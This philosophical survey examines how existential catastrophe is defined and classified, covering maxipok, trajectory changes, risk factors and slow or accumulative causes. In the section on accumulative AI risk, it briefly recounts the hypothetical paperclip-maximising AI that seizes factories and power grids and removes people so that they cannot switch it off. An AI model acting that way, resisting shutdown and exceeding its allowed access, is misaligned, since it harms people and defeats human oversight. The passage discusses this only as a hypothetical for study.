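One option is to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's actual value. The thousand-year dark age would count only if the future was short, and the permanent 1 per cent loss would not count. Because this definition depends on how things turn out, people can never be certain in advance that an event meets it. If a dictatorship takes over the world and everyone expects it to last for ever, but it falls after two centuries, the takeover was probably not an existential catastrophe.

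The definition also has an odd implication for trivial acts, which can affect who is born later. If helping someone across the road led unpredictably to a permanent tyranny a century later, the help would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but perhaps acceptable, since it would not have been rational to spend huge resources on preventing it.

A definition based on expected value includes more of the temporary harms. Like Cotton-Barratt and Ord, Greaves thinks that a worldwide dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown should count, even if people eventually escape. The dark age would also count if, when it began, it had been very likely to last for ever. The permanent 1 per cent loss still does not count, because the definition again requires the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

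Defining existential catastrophe by lost expected value also includes a stranger case. In this case, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than the expected number who will live after 2200, and tortures all of them throughout their lives. The victims leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. If there are enough victims, the loss is as great as the loss from extinction, even though the torture ends within two centuries.

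Greaves would rather leave out the case of a vast but brief burst of suffering, so her preferred definition requires a permanent loss. Her reason is practical. None of the dangers that people actually worry about takes this form, so requiring permanence helps to focus attention on realistic cases. She accepts that a temporary harm could be as bad as extinction, as it is in her example.

In one sense the sadist's crime is permanent, because it will always be true that the sadist destroyed a large part of the value that people in the 2020s could have expected. Greaves suggests a stricter test, under which a loss is permanent only if, at every later time, the future from then on has lost a large fraction of its expected value. The sadist's crime fails this test because the future from 2200 onwards has not lost that much, and the dark age fails it once its thousand years are up. A dictatorship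 that people overthrow would also fail if the test were about how things turn out. Greaves wants to include that case, which requires applying the test to what was likely at the time of the takeover.

The remaining option is to speak of lost potential, as Bostrom and Ord do. Greaves considers defining humanity's potential as the value of the best future still possible. A dark age that might end would hardly reduce potential in this sense, but neither would the nearly permanent dictatorship in her example, because the best future after an escape would still be possible. She then considers defining potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible policy. This definition also excludes too much, because a permanent dictatorship is a catastrophe precisely when people will not follow the best policy. She concludes that "potential", properly understood, amounts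 to expected value.

These definitions exclude small permanent losses by including the words "large fraction" or an equivalent, but none gives a reason for the exclusion. Greaves accepts that the threshold is vague or arbitrary, and thinks it should be, because the concept is vague in the same way. If the threshold were 50 per cent, a permanent loss of 49 per cent of everything humanity could have had would not be an existential catastrophe.

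### When "unrecoverable" means "unlikely to recover"

The line between recoverable and unrecoverable harms may be just as arbitrary. Greaves points out that hardly anything is strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. If "unrecoverable" meant that recovery was impossible, almost nothing would qualify, so in practice it has to mean that recovery is very unlikely.

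But if recovery is a matter of probability, setbacks differ only in degree. Suppose humanity has a 50 per cent chance of a long and flourishing future. A nuclear war might lower the chance to 20 per cent, a terrible pandemic to 45 per cent and a severe financial crisis to 49.9 per cent. Anyone who wants to rank these events has to estimate the three probabilities, and the label "unrecoverable" then adds no information.

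A similar argument can be made about permanent collapse. If a collapse confined humanity to the Earth, most of the loss would come from humanity dying out much earlier than it otherwise would have. On this reasoning, "unrecoverable collapse" amounts to a high probability of early extinction and needs no category of its own. The argument is less convincing for a tyranny that spreads through space and lasts as long as the stars, because the loss there is in how people live.

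The probabilistic reading has an awkward result for pessimists. If a condition counted as unrecoverable whenever the chance of a flourishing future was below 10 per cent, someone who put humanity's present chance at 5 per cent would have to say that the world was already in an unrecoverable state. Greaves's approach avoids this by measuring each loss against what humanity could have expected beforehand. An event that lowered the chance from 5 to 1 per cent would remove four-fifths of the expected value, enough to count as an existential catastrophe, whereas a fall from 5 to 4 per cent would remove only a fifth and would not count.

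The objection shows that recoverable and unrecoverable harms do not differ in kind, but a cut-off on a continuous scale can still be useful, as it is when doctors diagnose high blood pressure. Whether the cut-off is useful here depends on how many likely futures are close to it.

### Trajectory changes

Some philosophers agree with Bostrom that the distant future is important but think his category leaves out too much of what affects it. In 2013 Nick Beckstead argued that Bostrom had shown the long-term future matters enormously, but not that reducing existential risk is the best way to improve it. Beckstead used the term "trajectory change" for a lasting change in the course of the world's development. An existential catastrophe is an extreme example. The United States Constitution is a smaller one, because a particular group of men wrote it and could easily have written it differently,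 but it is now hard to change.

Beckstead distinguishes trajectory changes from advances that merely come sooner, such as Thomas Edison's light bulb, which someone else would have invented later. Bostrom's comparison of risk and delay is a good argument for prioritising existential risk over speeding up such advances. It does not show that existential risk takes priority over smaller trajectory changes, because those could also last as long as civilisation does.

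MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to compare such changes without a threshold. The significance of a state of affairs is the average value it adds per unit of time, its persistence is how long it lasts, and its total value is the product of the two. In these terms, the dark age is highly significant but not very persistent, and the permanent 1 per cent loss is the reverse.

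Contingency is how much of this value depends on a particular decision or event. If the founders in the earlier example had rejected their wasteful rule, perhaps someone else would have imposed it 100,000 years later anyway. Their decision would then be responsible for only the first 100,000 years of the loss, which amounts to 1,000 years' worth of value. That is only twice the loss from the dark age, even though the rule lasts for ever. A harm's permanence therefore matters only to the extent that people could have prevented the harm rather than just postponed it.

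In a comment on the EA Forum, MacAskill complained that the term "existential risk" fails to distinguish two quite different ways of affecting the future and is easily confused with extinction risk. He noted that a 20 per cent existential risk does not imply an 80 per cent chance of survival, because humanity can survive an existential catastrophe.

He took up the issue again in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from August 2025, one of which, *No Easy Eutopia*, he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. The most direct attack on maxipok came a few months later. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability that humanity avoids existential catastrophe if nobody takes the action, and K the expected value of the future if it does avoid one. Let P′ and K′ be the same quantities if someone takes the action. With the value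 of a catastrophe set at zero, the change in expected value is

ΔEV = (P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K)

They call (P′ − P)K the action's existential impact, because it comes from a change in the probability of catastrophe. They call P′(K′ − K) its trajectory impact, because it comes from a change in how good the future is without a catastrophe.

Their main example is a choice about world government. In it, terrorists could soon have biological weapons capable of killing everyone, and there is a 1 per cent chance that this will happen. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and reduce cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent worse at every later time.

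Suppose that there are no other existential risks and that a future without the world government is worth 100. The existential impact of creating it is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1. The trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. Overall, the world government makes the future worse by 4, but it is still the right choice under maxipok because it raises the probability of an okay outcome from 99 to 100 per cent. The world government would be the better choice only if the risk of extinction were above 5 per cent.

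### Whether the future is all or nothing

Bostrom defended the drasticness condition in his reply to Beckstead. In the passage that MacAskill and Assadi quote, he said that the concept of existential risk is more useful if nearly all the likely futures are either very good or very bad, and accepted that it is less useful if there is a wide range of equally plausible scenarios in between. MacAskill and Assadi use the name Dichotomy for the assumption that likely futures fall into these two separate groups. If it is true, permanent losses of 1 or 40 per cent will hardly ever happen, and a typology can safely leave them out.

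Bostrom suggested one reason to believe it: many sufficiently good civilisations would move closer to the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. They object that a single immortal dictator could rule in any number of ways. He might discover what is morally best and not care, or avoid finding out in case it changed his mind.

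They also discuss an economic argument for convergence. As people get richer, they run out of selfish things worth buying, so extremely rich people with even a weak wish to do good might spend almost everything on it. But some selfish desires, such as the wish to live as long as possible, may never be satisfied. People who spend their fortunes on moral aims may also have the wrong aims, such as filling the galaxy with temples to their god.

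Dichotomy may also be true because there is a limit to how good the future can be. MacAskill and Assadi describe a utopia of a hundred billion happy and free people on an unspoiled Earth. Many people would think it close to the best possible world. If they are right, almost any decent future would be near the top of the scale, and little would lie between success and disaster. However, a limit on how bad the future can be is much harder to believe in, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. Bad futures could then vary enormously, and the choice between them would matter even if all the good ones were about equal.

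Dichotomy could also be true if the best uses of resources are over a thousand times better than typical ones, because any future not devoted to them would be worth almost nothing by comparison. Some evidence supports this. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of light, sound or weight grows much more slowly than the physical quantity does. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right because the evidence comes from present-day humans and the question is about any possible mind.

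Their best argument against Dichotomy does not depend on how these questions are settled. Different groups may divide the resources of space among themselves. If a group that puts those resources to the best use gets 60 per cent, and the others produce almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 60 per cent of the maximum. A slight increase in that group's share would improve the future slightly and permanently, but would not prevent a drastic loss.

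This example depends on the size of the group's share. If the group gets only 30 per cent, humanity loses 70 per cent of the possible value, which is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a loss of half. The argument is also weaker if thousands of groups with different values take a share, because their differences might average out, leaving a total that nobody today could do much to change. Still, the possibility that a few large powers will divide space makes middling futures a serious prospect, and Dichotomy has to rule them out.

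Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of anything short of an existential catastrophe will eventually disappear. Constitutions, religions and empires all fade, so perhaps no partial loss is permanent. MacAskill and Assadi object that if every human institution fades, a worldwide tyranny will fade too, and then only the end of civilisation has permanent effects. Someone who accepts this should maximise the chance that civilisation survives and drop permanent dystopia from the list of existential risks.

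They also doubt that all effects will fade over time, and think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. Advanced AI systems could copy themselves exactly and enforce a constitution indefinitely, and star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever settled them first could keep them. Under those conditions, a temporary harm could become permanent in stages. A dictator who is secure for only ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then acquire AI that keeps the regime in power permanently. These forecasts depend on technology that nobody has built yet, but if they are even roughly right, it may be impossible to tell at the start whether a persistent harm will become permanent.

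### How high to set the threshold

Bostrom also warned Beckstead that making a principle more accurate can make it less useful. One can always make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, until all that remains is that people should do whatever is best. Nobody could object to that, but it would not help anyone decide what to do.

Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb, so its defenders can accept that it gives the wrong answer about the world government. A rule of thumb should be judged by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might actually follow. MacAskill and Assadi test the stronger claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long term, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best at reducing existential risk. They illustrate these two thresholds with 90 and 88 per cent of the maximum. Someone could reject the stronger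 claim and still find maxipok useful.

Defenders can also rely on a weaker form of Dichotomy. Perhaps most lock-ins that would take humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than a tenth of those futures' value. Those lock-ins would already count as existential catastrophes, so maxipok would go wrong only in the remaining cases. Maxipok may also be easier to agree on. Governments with opposite ideas about the ideal society can all promise not to end the world, but they are unlikely to agree on which values to make permanent.

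These are good reasons to have a threshold, but they do not show that it should be as high as Bostrom's. MacAskill and Assadi also set a threshold. They propose that people who care about the long term should work on "grand challenges", which are events where people's decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Their examples include the rights of digital beings and the governance of space.

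A better argument for a high threshold is that small effects on the distant future are hard to predict. The world-government example assumes a 5 per cent loss, but in practice one expert might expect such a government to make the future 5 per cent worse and another might expect it to make the future 5 per cent better, and nobody could wait long enough to find out who was right. It is usually easier to tell whether an action makes extinction more or less likely. But this argument is about what people can know, so it does not justify ignoring a small permanent loss that they can clearly foresee.

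A threshold of 0.1 per cent would include some small permanent losses, such as the 1 per cent loss, which is ten times the threshold. The thousand-year dark age would qualify easily in a 10,000-year future, but in a billion-year future the loss would have to be 2,000 times as large. Even Bostrom's critics would therefore exclude a harm that ruined forty generations, unless it was likely to change what came afterwards.

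## The view that the typology overlooks slow causes

A harm that ruins forty generations could change what comes afterwards by leaving people unable to withstand the next disaster. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas say they think researchers pay too little attention to this possibility. They largely accept Bostrom's account of the outcomes humanity should avoid, but object that researchers have mostly studied single events, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, that would lead directly and fairly quickly to disaster. Slower, more complex routes could lead to the same outcomes, and may be more likely.

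The complaint depends on a distinction between outcomes, such as "permanent stagnation", and causes, such as an asteroid impact. A nuclear war could lead to extinction, collapse without recovery, or recovery, and collapse without recovery could follow a war, an epidemic or soil exhaustion. Bostrom's four classes sort outcomes, so they could cover every possible outcome and still not help a researcher decide which causes to study.

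### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Liu, Lauta and Maas borrow a formula from research on ordinary disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human society that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the contact between the two. In their words, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". When an earthquake flattens a town, the earthquake is the hazard, the badly built houses are the vulnerability, and the town's location in an earthquake zone is the exposure. The same earthquake under an empty desert would not be a disaster, because nobody would be exposed to it.

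Nathaniel Cooke, who wrote an introduction to disaster research for the EA Forum, warns against putting numbers into formulas like this one, which are only shorthand for how the parts combine. Made-up numbers still help to show why vulnerability matters. Suppose that each of five unrelated hazards has a 2 per cent chance of destroying civilisation this century. The chance that at least one does so is 9.6 per cent. Removing one hazard lowers this to 7.8 per cent. But if all five would do their damage through the same weakness, such as a food system with no reserves, and repairing it halved the danger from each, the total would fall to 4.9 per cent.

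Liu, Lauta and Maas make an exception for hazards so powerful that no preparation would help, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. For all other hazards, they sort vulnerabilities and exposures by how people come to have them.

| How it arises | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| From existing at all | Human bodies need a steady supply of food, water and air | Earth has supervolcanoes |
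| Passively or indirectly | The world has no working defence against asteroids | People hunt and fish faster than stocks recover |
| Actively or directly | Farms across the world grow uniform strains of a few staple crops | Farms and cities replace forests |
| Intentionally | Nuclear forces stand ready to launch on a warning that could be false | States keep nuclear weapons to deter one another |

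The passive, active and intentional kinds of vulnerability correspond to the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention. Passive and active vulnerabilities may be built (a flaw in a computer chip that everyone uses), institutional (no global body responsible for a danger) or cultural (a population that distrusts its government's advice in an emergency). The typology sorts exposures by whether society or nature is directly at risk.

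The typology's categories overlap. For example, extreme climate change is listed among the indirect exposures of nature, while governments' failure to coordinate against it counts as an active institutional vulnerability. The typology is therefore more useful for checking whether a risk has been overlooked than for assigning each risk to a single category.

The entries on the list can easily combine into a disaster without any spectacular hazard. In a hypothetical case, a fungus infects the strain of wheat that most of the world grows and cuts the harvest by a fifth. Exporting countries ban sales abroad. Importing countries have let their grain stocks run down, and when their governments announce rationing, people who have distrusted officials for decades hoard food instead. Riots close the ports, fertiliser stops arriving, and the next harvest is worse. People could have coped with any one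 of the fungus, the export bans, the low grain stocks or the distrust. For this to become an existential catastrophe, though, something would also have to stop people from ever rebuilding.

The weaknesses in such a story may take generations to build up, but the collapse could be quick. Liu, Lauta and Maas quote the historian Niall Ferguson, who compares a civilisation to a sandcastle that a single extra grain can bring down. Someone who watched only for slow collapses, or only for asteroids, would miss an apocalypse that had "boring" causes but happened within a single year.

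They also admit that trying to remove a vulnerability may create new dangers, and that people often accept exposure for good reasons. After Hurricane Katrina, the United States government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans, knowing that the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. Residents of Tehran and San Francisco also stay despite the risk of earthquakes.

### Critical systems and how failures spread

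Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024) break risks down differently in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, which first appeared in 2018. They start with a critical system, meaning one that, if disturbed beyond some limit, could seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems range from the physical and chemical conditions for life, through cells and organs, to ecosystems and human arrangements such as food supply and health care. Avin and colleagues then look for a mechanism that could spread the failure across the world, and for the reasons people might fail to prevent or contain it.

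An asteroid impact, for example, becomes a global catastrophe if people lack the technology to deflect the asteroid, dust from the impact spreads through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight makes the food system collapse. Failures can also spread through human networks such as trade and air travel, or through things that copy themselves, including viruses, computer worms and ideologies. Failures of prevention range from one person's bad judgement to a lack of international enforcement. In the case of Fukushima, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it.

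This breakdown shows that very different hazards can cause harm in the same way. Asteroids, huge volcanic eruptions and nuclear wars could all block enough sunlight to cause mass starvation, so a way to produce food without sunlight would help against all of them. Sudden hazards, too, would do much of their damage indirectly.

Avin and colleagues include a slow example, the view that the people of Easter Island cut down palms to make canoes and so damaged the island's ecology until its food system failed. Archaeologists dispute whether the society collapsed in this way. Most of the paper's other examples are fast. Of the eight scenarios it classifies, which include pandemics, nuclear war and weaponised AI, only ecosystem collapse is clearly gradual. A classification by causes can also end up with mostly sudden hazards if its users begin with familiar hazards.

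### Soil loss in the two schemes

Suppose that the world's farms grow 30 per cent more food than people need, and that soil loss cuts the harvest by 0.3 per cent a year while demand stays the same. The surplus would last for 87 years, but a drought could cause a shortage sooner. A drought that cut the harvest by a tenth would still leave 17 per cent more food than people needed if it came this year, but about 2 per cent too little if it came in 60 years.

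| Part of the story | *Governing Boring Apocalypses* | Avin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Drought cuts one harvest by a tenth | Hazard | Threat that pushes the food system past its limit |
| Soil gets thinner every year | Active vulnerability, or direct exposure of nature | Decline of one critical system on which another depends |
| Many countries rely on a few exporters | Active institutional vulnerability | Spread through a human network |
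| No international body protects soil | Passive institutional vulnerability | Failure of prevention above the level of the state |

Soil loss could fit in two places in the first scheme, depending on whether one sees thin soil as a weakness of the food system or farming as an assault on nature. Either way, a reader using the scheme would look at the sixty years before the drought, when people could still address the loss cheaply.

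Avin and colleagues point out that a regional crop failure falls far short of a global catastrophe. Advocates of the soil case therefore have the harder task of explaining how the failure would spread. Soil loss in one country does not thin the soil elsewhere. Panic buying and export bans could spread a shortage, but in ordinary years trade eases shortages, because countries with good harvests sell to those with bad ones. If soils wore out at different times in different places, trade might protect people for most of the century and then fail when several regions had shortages at once.

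Neither scheme determines what kind of catastrophe this would be. The same causes could lead to a famine followed by recovery or to a permanent collapse, so classifying causes cannot replace classifying outcomes.

### Why people might neglect creeping dangers

Karin Kuhlemann (2018), in *Complexity, creeping normalcy and conceit*, divides global catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. In Cooke's summary, sexy risks, such as asteroid strikes and hostile AI, belong clearly to one or a few academic disciplines. They would strike within hours or at most a few years, and they involve impressive technology as the cause, the solution or both. Unsexy risks belong to no single discipline, build up gradually, and come mainly from how people ordinarily behave. They often consist of hidden damage to something everyone shares, and preventing them may require radical social change.

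The creeping normalcy in her title is people's tendency to adjust their idea of what is normal as conditions get worse. In the soil example, a farmer who compares one harvest with the last would have to notice a drop of 0.3 per cent, which is far smaller than the effect of the weather. After sixty years the harvest is down by a sixth, but few of the farmers who remember the old yields are still working.

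In a conference talk, *Sexy vs Unsexy catastrophic risks* (2019), Kuhlemann argued that people neglect unsexy risks, play them down or reclassify them as something else, and that these risks may be far more urgent than some or all of the sexy ones. She attributed the neglect to the risks' complexity and people's cognitive biases. That explanation could be right about soil. But people may also put off dealing with a slow danger because they reasonably expect to have time later, so a lack of attention alone doesn't show that they are making a mistake.

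Climate change, one of Cooke's unsexy risks, only partly fits the claim of neglect. It has a treaty and regular United Nations conferences, which is more than most sexy risks have. Her main example is human overpopulation, though Cooke reports that the vast majority of scholars of global catastrophe do not take it seriously as a catastrophic risk. Birth rates have fallen across most of the world, which makes overpopulation a weak test case, but the distinction between sexy and unsexy risks does not depend on it.

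Kuhlemann also goes further than Liu, Lauta and Maas by questioning whether existential risks are far more pressing than other global catastrophes. If they are not, a slow disaster could deserve priority even if humanity were certain to recover. No list of causes can resolve this dispute, because it is about how much weight to give the distant future.

### Definitions and indirect causes in *Democratising Risk*

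In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) object to the definition of existential risk. They call the dominant way of studying the subject a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in exploring ways of life beyond the human. Total utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of well-being, and strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, people should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the very long run. According to Cremer and Kemp, abstract definitions conceal these assumptions, which few people alive today share.

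Cremer and Kemp's best example is a humanity that lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom would class this as permanent stagnation, and so as an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think many people would find it strange to equate the two.

Bostrom can answer that two outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad. Maxipok, however, treats them alike, since neither is an "okay outcome". Bostrom's definition requires a drastic loss, so Cremer and Kemp are less fair when they write that his typology counts as failure anything short of the full use of every option and all available matter.

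They propose studying how humanity could die out or suffer a global catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. This would simplify work on slow causes. For example, a soil scientist could estimate the chance of a famine that killed half of humanity without first deciding whether a peaceful farming world would be a tragedy.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the dominant approach uses arbitrary categories of risk and ignores what risk researchers in other fields have learned. They mention the schemes of Liu and Avin as two of the few alternatives, but concede that neither contains a new definition of existential risk. A scholar could therefore adopt either scheme and keep Bostrom's definition unchanged.

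### Climate change as an indirect contributor

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, apply this way of thinking to the best-known slow danger. They ask whether climate change could lead to the collapse of societies worldwide, or even eventually to human extinction, and argue that researchers know far too little about the worst cases. They give four reasons for concern:

- Climate change has contributed to the collapse or transformation of many past societies, and to all five of the great mass extinctions in the fossil record.
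- It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics.
- Lost land, economic damage and shortages of food and water could build up together until several systems failed at once.
- It could leave humanity unable to recover from a separate catastrophe, such as a nuclear war.

The last reason resembles Bostrom's worry that resource depletion could block a recovery. The historical evidence supports part of the argument, since climate change has helped to bring down past societies. But those collapses were regional, and people elsewhere survived. The mass extinctions were global, but they all happened before any species could grow food indoors.

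A precursor to the paper, *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Beard, Holt and colleagues, 2021), described possible "global systems death spirals", in which failing ecosystems and failing human systems make each other worse. In the soil example, hungry farmers might plough steep hillsides they would once have left alone, causing more erosion and more hunger. Such loops could speed up a slow harm that had seemed manageable for decades.

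Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie published a reply to *Climate Endgame* later in 2022. They argued that people should neither understate nor overstate catastrophic climate risks, and that climate research already relies heavily on scenarios with implausibly high emissions. Kemp and colleagues answered that the risks were neglected, plausible and safe to study.

Both sides could be right about the research. Hundreds of studies can assume extreme emissions and estimate the effect on maize or sea level without tracing the consequences to war or state failure. More such studies would not fill the gap that Kemp and his colleagues describe. But if extreme warming is less likely than those studies assume, the chains of disaster that begin with it are less likely too. This criticism would not affect chains that begin with moderate warming and fragile institutions, which also fit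 the idea of a boring apocalypse better.

Policy remains weak on the links between climate and other systems. The Global Challenges Foundation's *GCF Risk report 2026* (2025) finds that governments still handle climate separately from food, biodiversity and finance. Climate change gets plenty of attention in its own right, but much less as a cause of other problems.

### Ord's risk factors

Ord has a reply to all of these critics in *The Precipice*, where he distinguishes existential risks from existential risk factors. Risk factors are conditions that make an existential catastrophe more likely but are not themselves existential catastrophes. He compares them to medical risk factors such as smoking and poor diet. A poisoned environment, a failing economy or a breakdown of trust between states could all qualify.

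To measure a factor, Ord compares the total existential risk with and without it. If X is an existential catastrophe at some point in the next century, the factor's contribution is

P(X, with the factor as it now is) − P(X, with the factor removed)

Ord's main example is war between great powers. He asks readers to estimate the total existential risk over the next hundred years, and then to estimate it again assuming the great powers will not fight one another in that time. He puts the total at about one in six, and guesses that roughly a tenth of it, or more than one percentage point, comes directly or indirectly from the possibility of such a war. By comparison, he puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about one in a thousand.

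Ord's method handles interacting causes well. Cooke imagines that climate change, inequality and AI-driven misinformation motivate a group of terrorists to release engineered diseases at airports, and that humanity dies out largely because dysfunctional governments respond too late. He then asks whether this was "extinction from synthetic biology". Ord's method doesn't require choosing a single cause. If removing any one of these conditions would have prevented the disaster, each of them contributed all of the risk from this scenario.

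As a result, the contributions of risk factors can add up to more than the total risk. Suppose that the only danger humanity faces is a 2 per cent chance of extinction, which would require both a famine and a plague. Preventing either one would remove the full 2 per cent, so their contributions add up to 4 per cent. A table of risk factors therefore cannot divide the danger into separate shares.

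The estimates are also uncertain. To judge how much soil loss contributes to the risk, someone has to imagine a century in which soils stay healthy and estimate how many wars, famines and failed governments it would avoid. Some critics already regard Ord's estimates for individual hazards as guesses that look more scientific than they are, and comparing two imagined centuries requires more guesswork. But critics who want to give slow causes more weight need some such comparison, even a rough one. Cooke reports that many scholars in the field think the right question is how much something could contribute to the overall level of extinction risk, which is very nearly Ord's question.

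### Whether slow harms matter only for what they cause

Ord's risk factors can include slow harms as causes of existential risk, but each harm counts only for how much it raises the total risk, however bad it is for the people who live through it. If soil loss caused centuries of hunger, and that hunger raised the total risk from 10 to 10.5 per cent by making nuclear war more likely, soil loss would contribute half a percentage point. It would contribute nothing if the total stayed at 10 per cent, even though just as many people would go hungry.

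The famine's contribution to the total risk could even be negative. Perhaps it would ruin the states that pay for research into new biological weapons, and the total risk would fall to 9.8 per cent. The famine would then count as what Ord calls a security factor, along with good institutions and peace between great powers.

Ord can still say that people should prevent famine for the ordinary reasons too, just as a doctor who measures how much smoking contributes to lung cancer can still say that smoking is expensive. The difficulty is that those reasons have little influence when someone combines his measure with maxipok.

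*Governing Boring Apocalypses* has the same difficulty. Liu, Lauta and Maas suggest that growing global inequality may increase humanity's exposure to existential risk by creating fault lines in society. This counts inequality as a cause of later disaster but leaves out the loss to the poor themselves, just as the paper leaves out losses that fall on particular peoples. They hope that better government would help people generally, but describe this as a side benefit. In their scheme, as in Ord's, a slow harm that lasts for a thousand years and leads to nothing worse does not count as existential.

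### A quarrel mostly about priorities

Bostrom's outcome classes are compatible with any list of causes. A table could have the four classes across the top and hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures down the side without moving any outcome to a different class.

The critics dislike the habit of listing asteroids, pandemics and AI one after another. Such a list is itself an incomplete classification of causes, and a better list of causes would correct it. Researchers close to Bostrom and Ord have also worked on this problem. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) classifies extinction risks by how the damage starts, how it reaches a global scale and how it reaches everyone. The critics' ideas have also gained wider attention. *What could go wrong?*, an article on lists of possible global crises, describes a 2023 United Nations report about hazards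 that could escalate to global or existential catastrophe when they combine with vulnerabilities and exposures.

Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that Bostrom's approach has crowded out others. They found that by May 2021 his 2002 and 2013 papers had 1,046 citations between them, while *Governing Boring Apocalypses* had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and one of his papers did come out sixteen years earlier. The figures show whose definition scholars use, but not whether that definition led them to ignore slow causes.

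There is still reason to give the typology some of the blame. People use "existential risk" to name hazards as well as the chance of an outcome, which encourages them to ask whether each hazard is an existential risk. They would probably decide that soil loss is not and leave it off the list. Ord's table of risks has no line for great-power war, so someone who read only the table would miss it, even though he estimates that it contributes more than ten times the risk he lists for climate change.

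Adding a second table, of risk factors, would fix that without changing the definition. It would not settle the priorities, because a factor that contributes a lot to existential risk may be very hard to reduce. Avin and colleagues say that the priority of measures that help against several dangers at once also depends on how likely the dangers are, how well the measures work and what they cost. Protecting soil might reduce existential risk by much less than preventing a great-power war would, but still be the better use of the next million dollars if that money can save a lot of soil and would have no noticeable effect on the great powers.

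## Gradual and accumulating AI risk as a test of the typology

Soil loss might end in a famine from which humanity recovers, so anyone who calls it existential has to explain why the damage would be permanent. Two recent papers on artificial intelligence (AI) try to show how a slow harm could become permanent. In one, the harm ends in a sudden collapse, while the outcome in the other requires no collapse and is harder to place in Bostrom's classes.

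### Many disruptions and one trigger

In a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about AI existential risk. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event on a huge scale kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. One of her examples is Bostrom's story of a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It seizes factories and power grids to make them, and removes people because they might switch it off.

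The accumulative hypothesis is that smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until "a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". No single AI system has to be very powerful. People usually treat these disruptions, such as fake videos, mass surveillance and lost jobs, as ethical or social problems, but Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to study them separately from existential risk.

She describes the process in four stages, which she takes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. A hypothetical banking crisis shows how they fit together:

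1. Perturbation: an AI model that many banks use starts to underrate the risk of lending to shipping firms.
2. Spread through a network: every bank that relies on the model lends too much.
3. Cascade: some shipping firms fail, the banks sell assets to raise cash, and automated traders respond to the falling prices by selling too.
4. Critical transition: the banks stop lending to one another, and firms that could borrow cheaply last week cannot borrow at all.

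Economies have recovered from similar crises. The four stages explain how a small fault can grow into a disaster, but not why that disaster would be permanent.

Kasirzadeh's main illustration, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technology and financial systems. Fake material is so common that rational public debate has become nearly impossible, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs.

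Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the financial markets, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too suspicious of one another to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to help abroad, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

This is a thought experiment, not a forecast or a measurement. Kasirzadeh describes the time axis on her graph of the two hypotheses as purely illustrative, and she says researchers still need to model these feedback loops and test the models against history and experiments.

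Bostrom would class the outcome as an unrecovered collapse, a form of permanent stagnation, if the survivors never rebuild, and as extinction if nobody survives. Kasirzadeh has therefore added a causal path to an outcome that the typology already includes. In the terms of *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, the years of manipulation and surveillance create a vulnerability and the cyberattack is the hazard.

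Her path includes a dramatic attack, but humanity may lose most of its prospects before the attack happens. Suppose the weakened world of 2040 has a 5 per cent chance each year of a shock big enough to cause the final collapse, and nobody will repair the weaknesses. The chance of collapse within fifty years is then about 92 per cent. On Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, the existential catastrophe would have happened while the weaknesses were building up, even if the grids survived until 2060. If people were likely to make repairs in time, most of the loss would come with the attack.

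### Whether ordinary harms add up

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier one, and points out that COVID-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think a collapse could become global, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent, since the same connections let countries share vaccines and restart trade.

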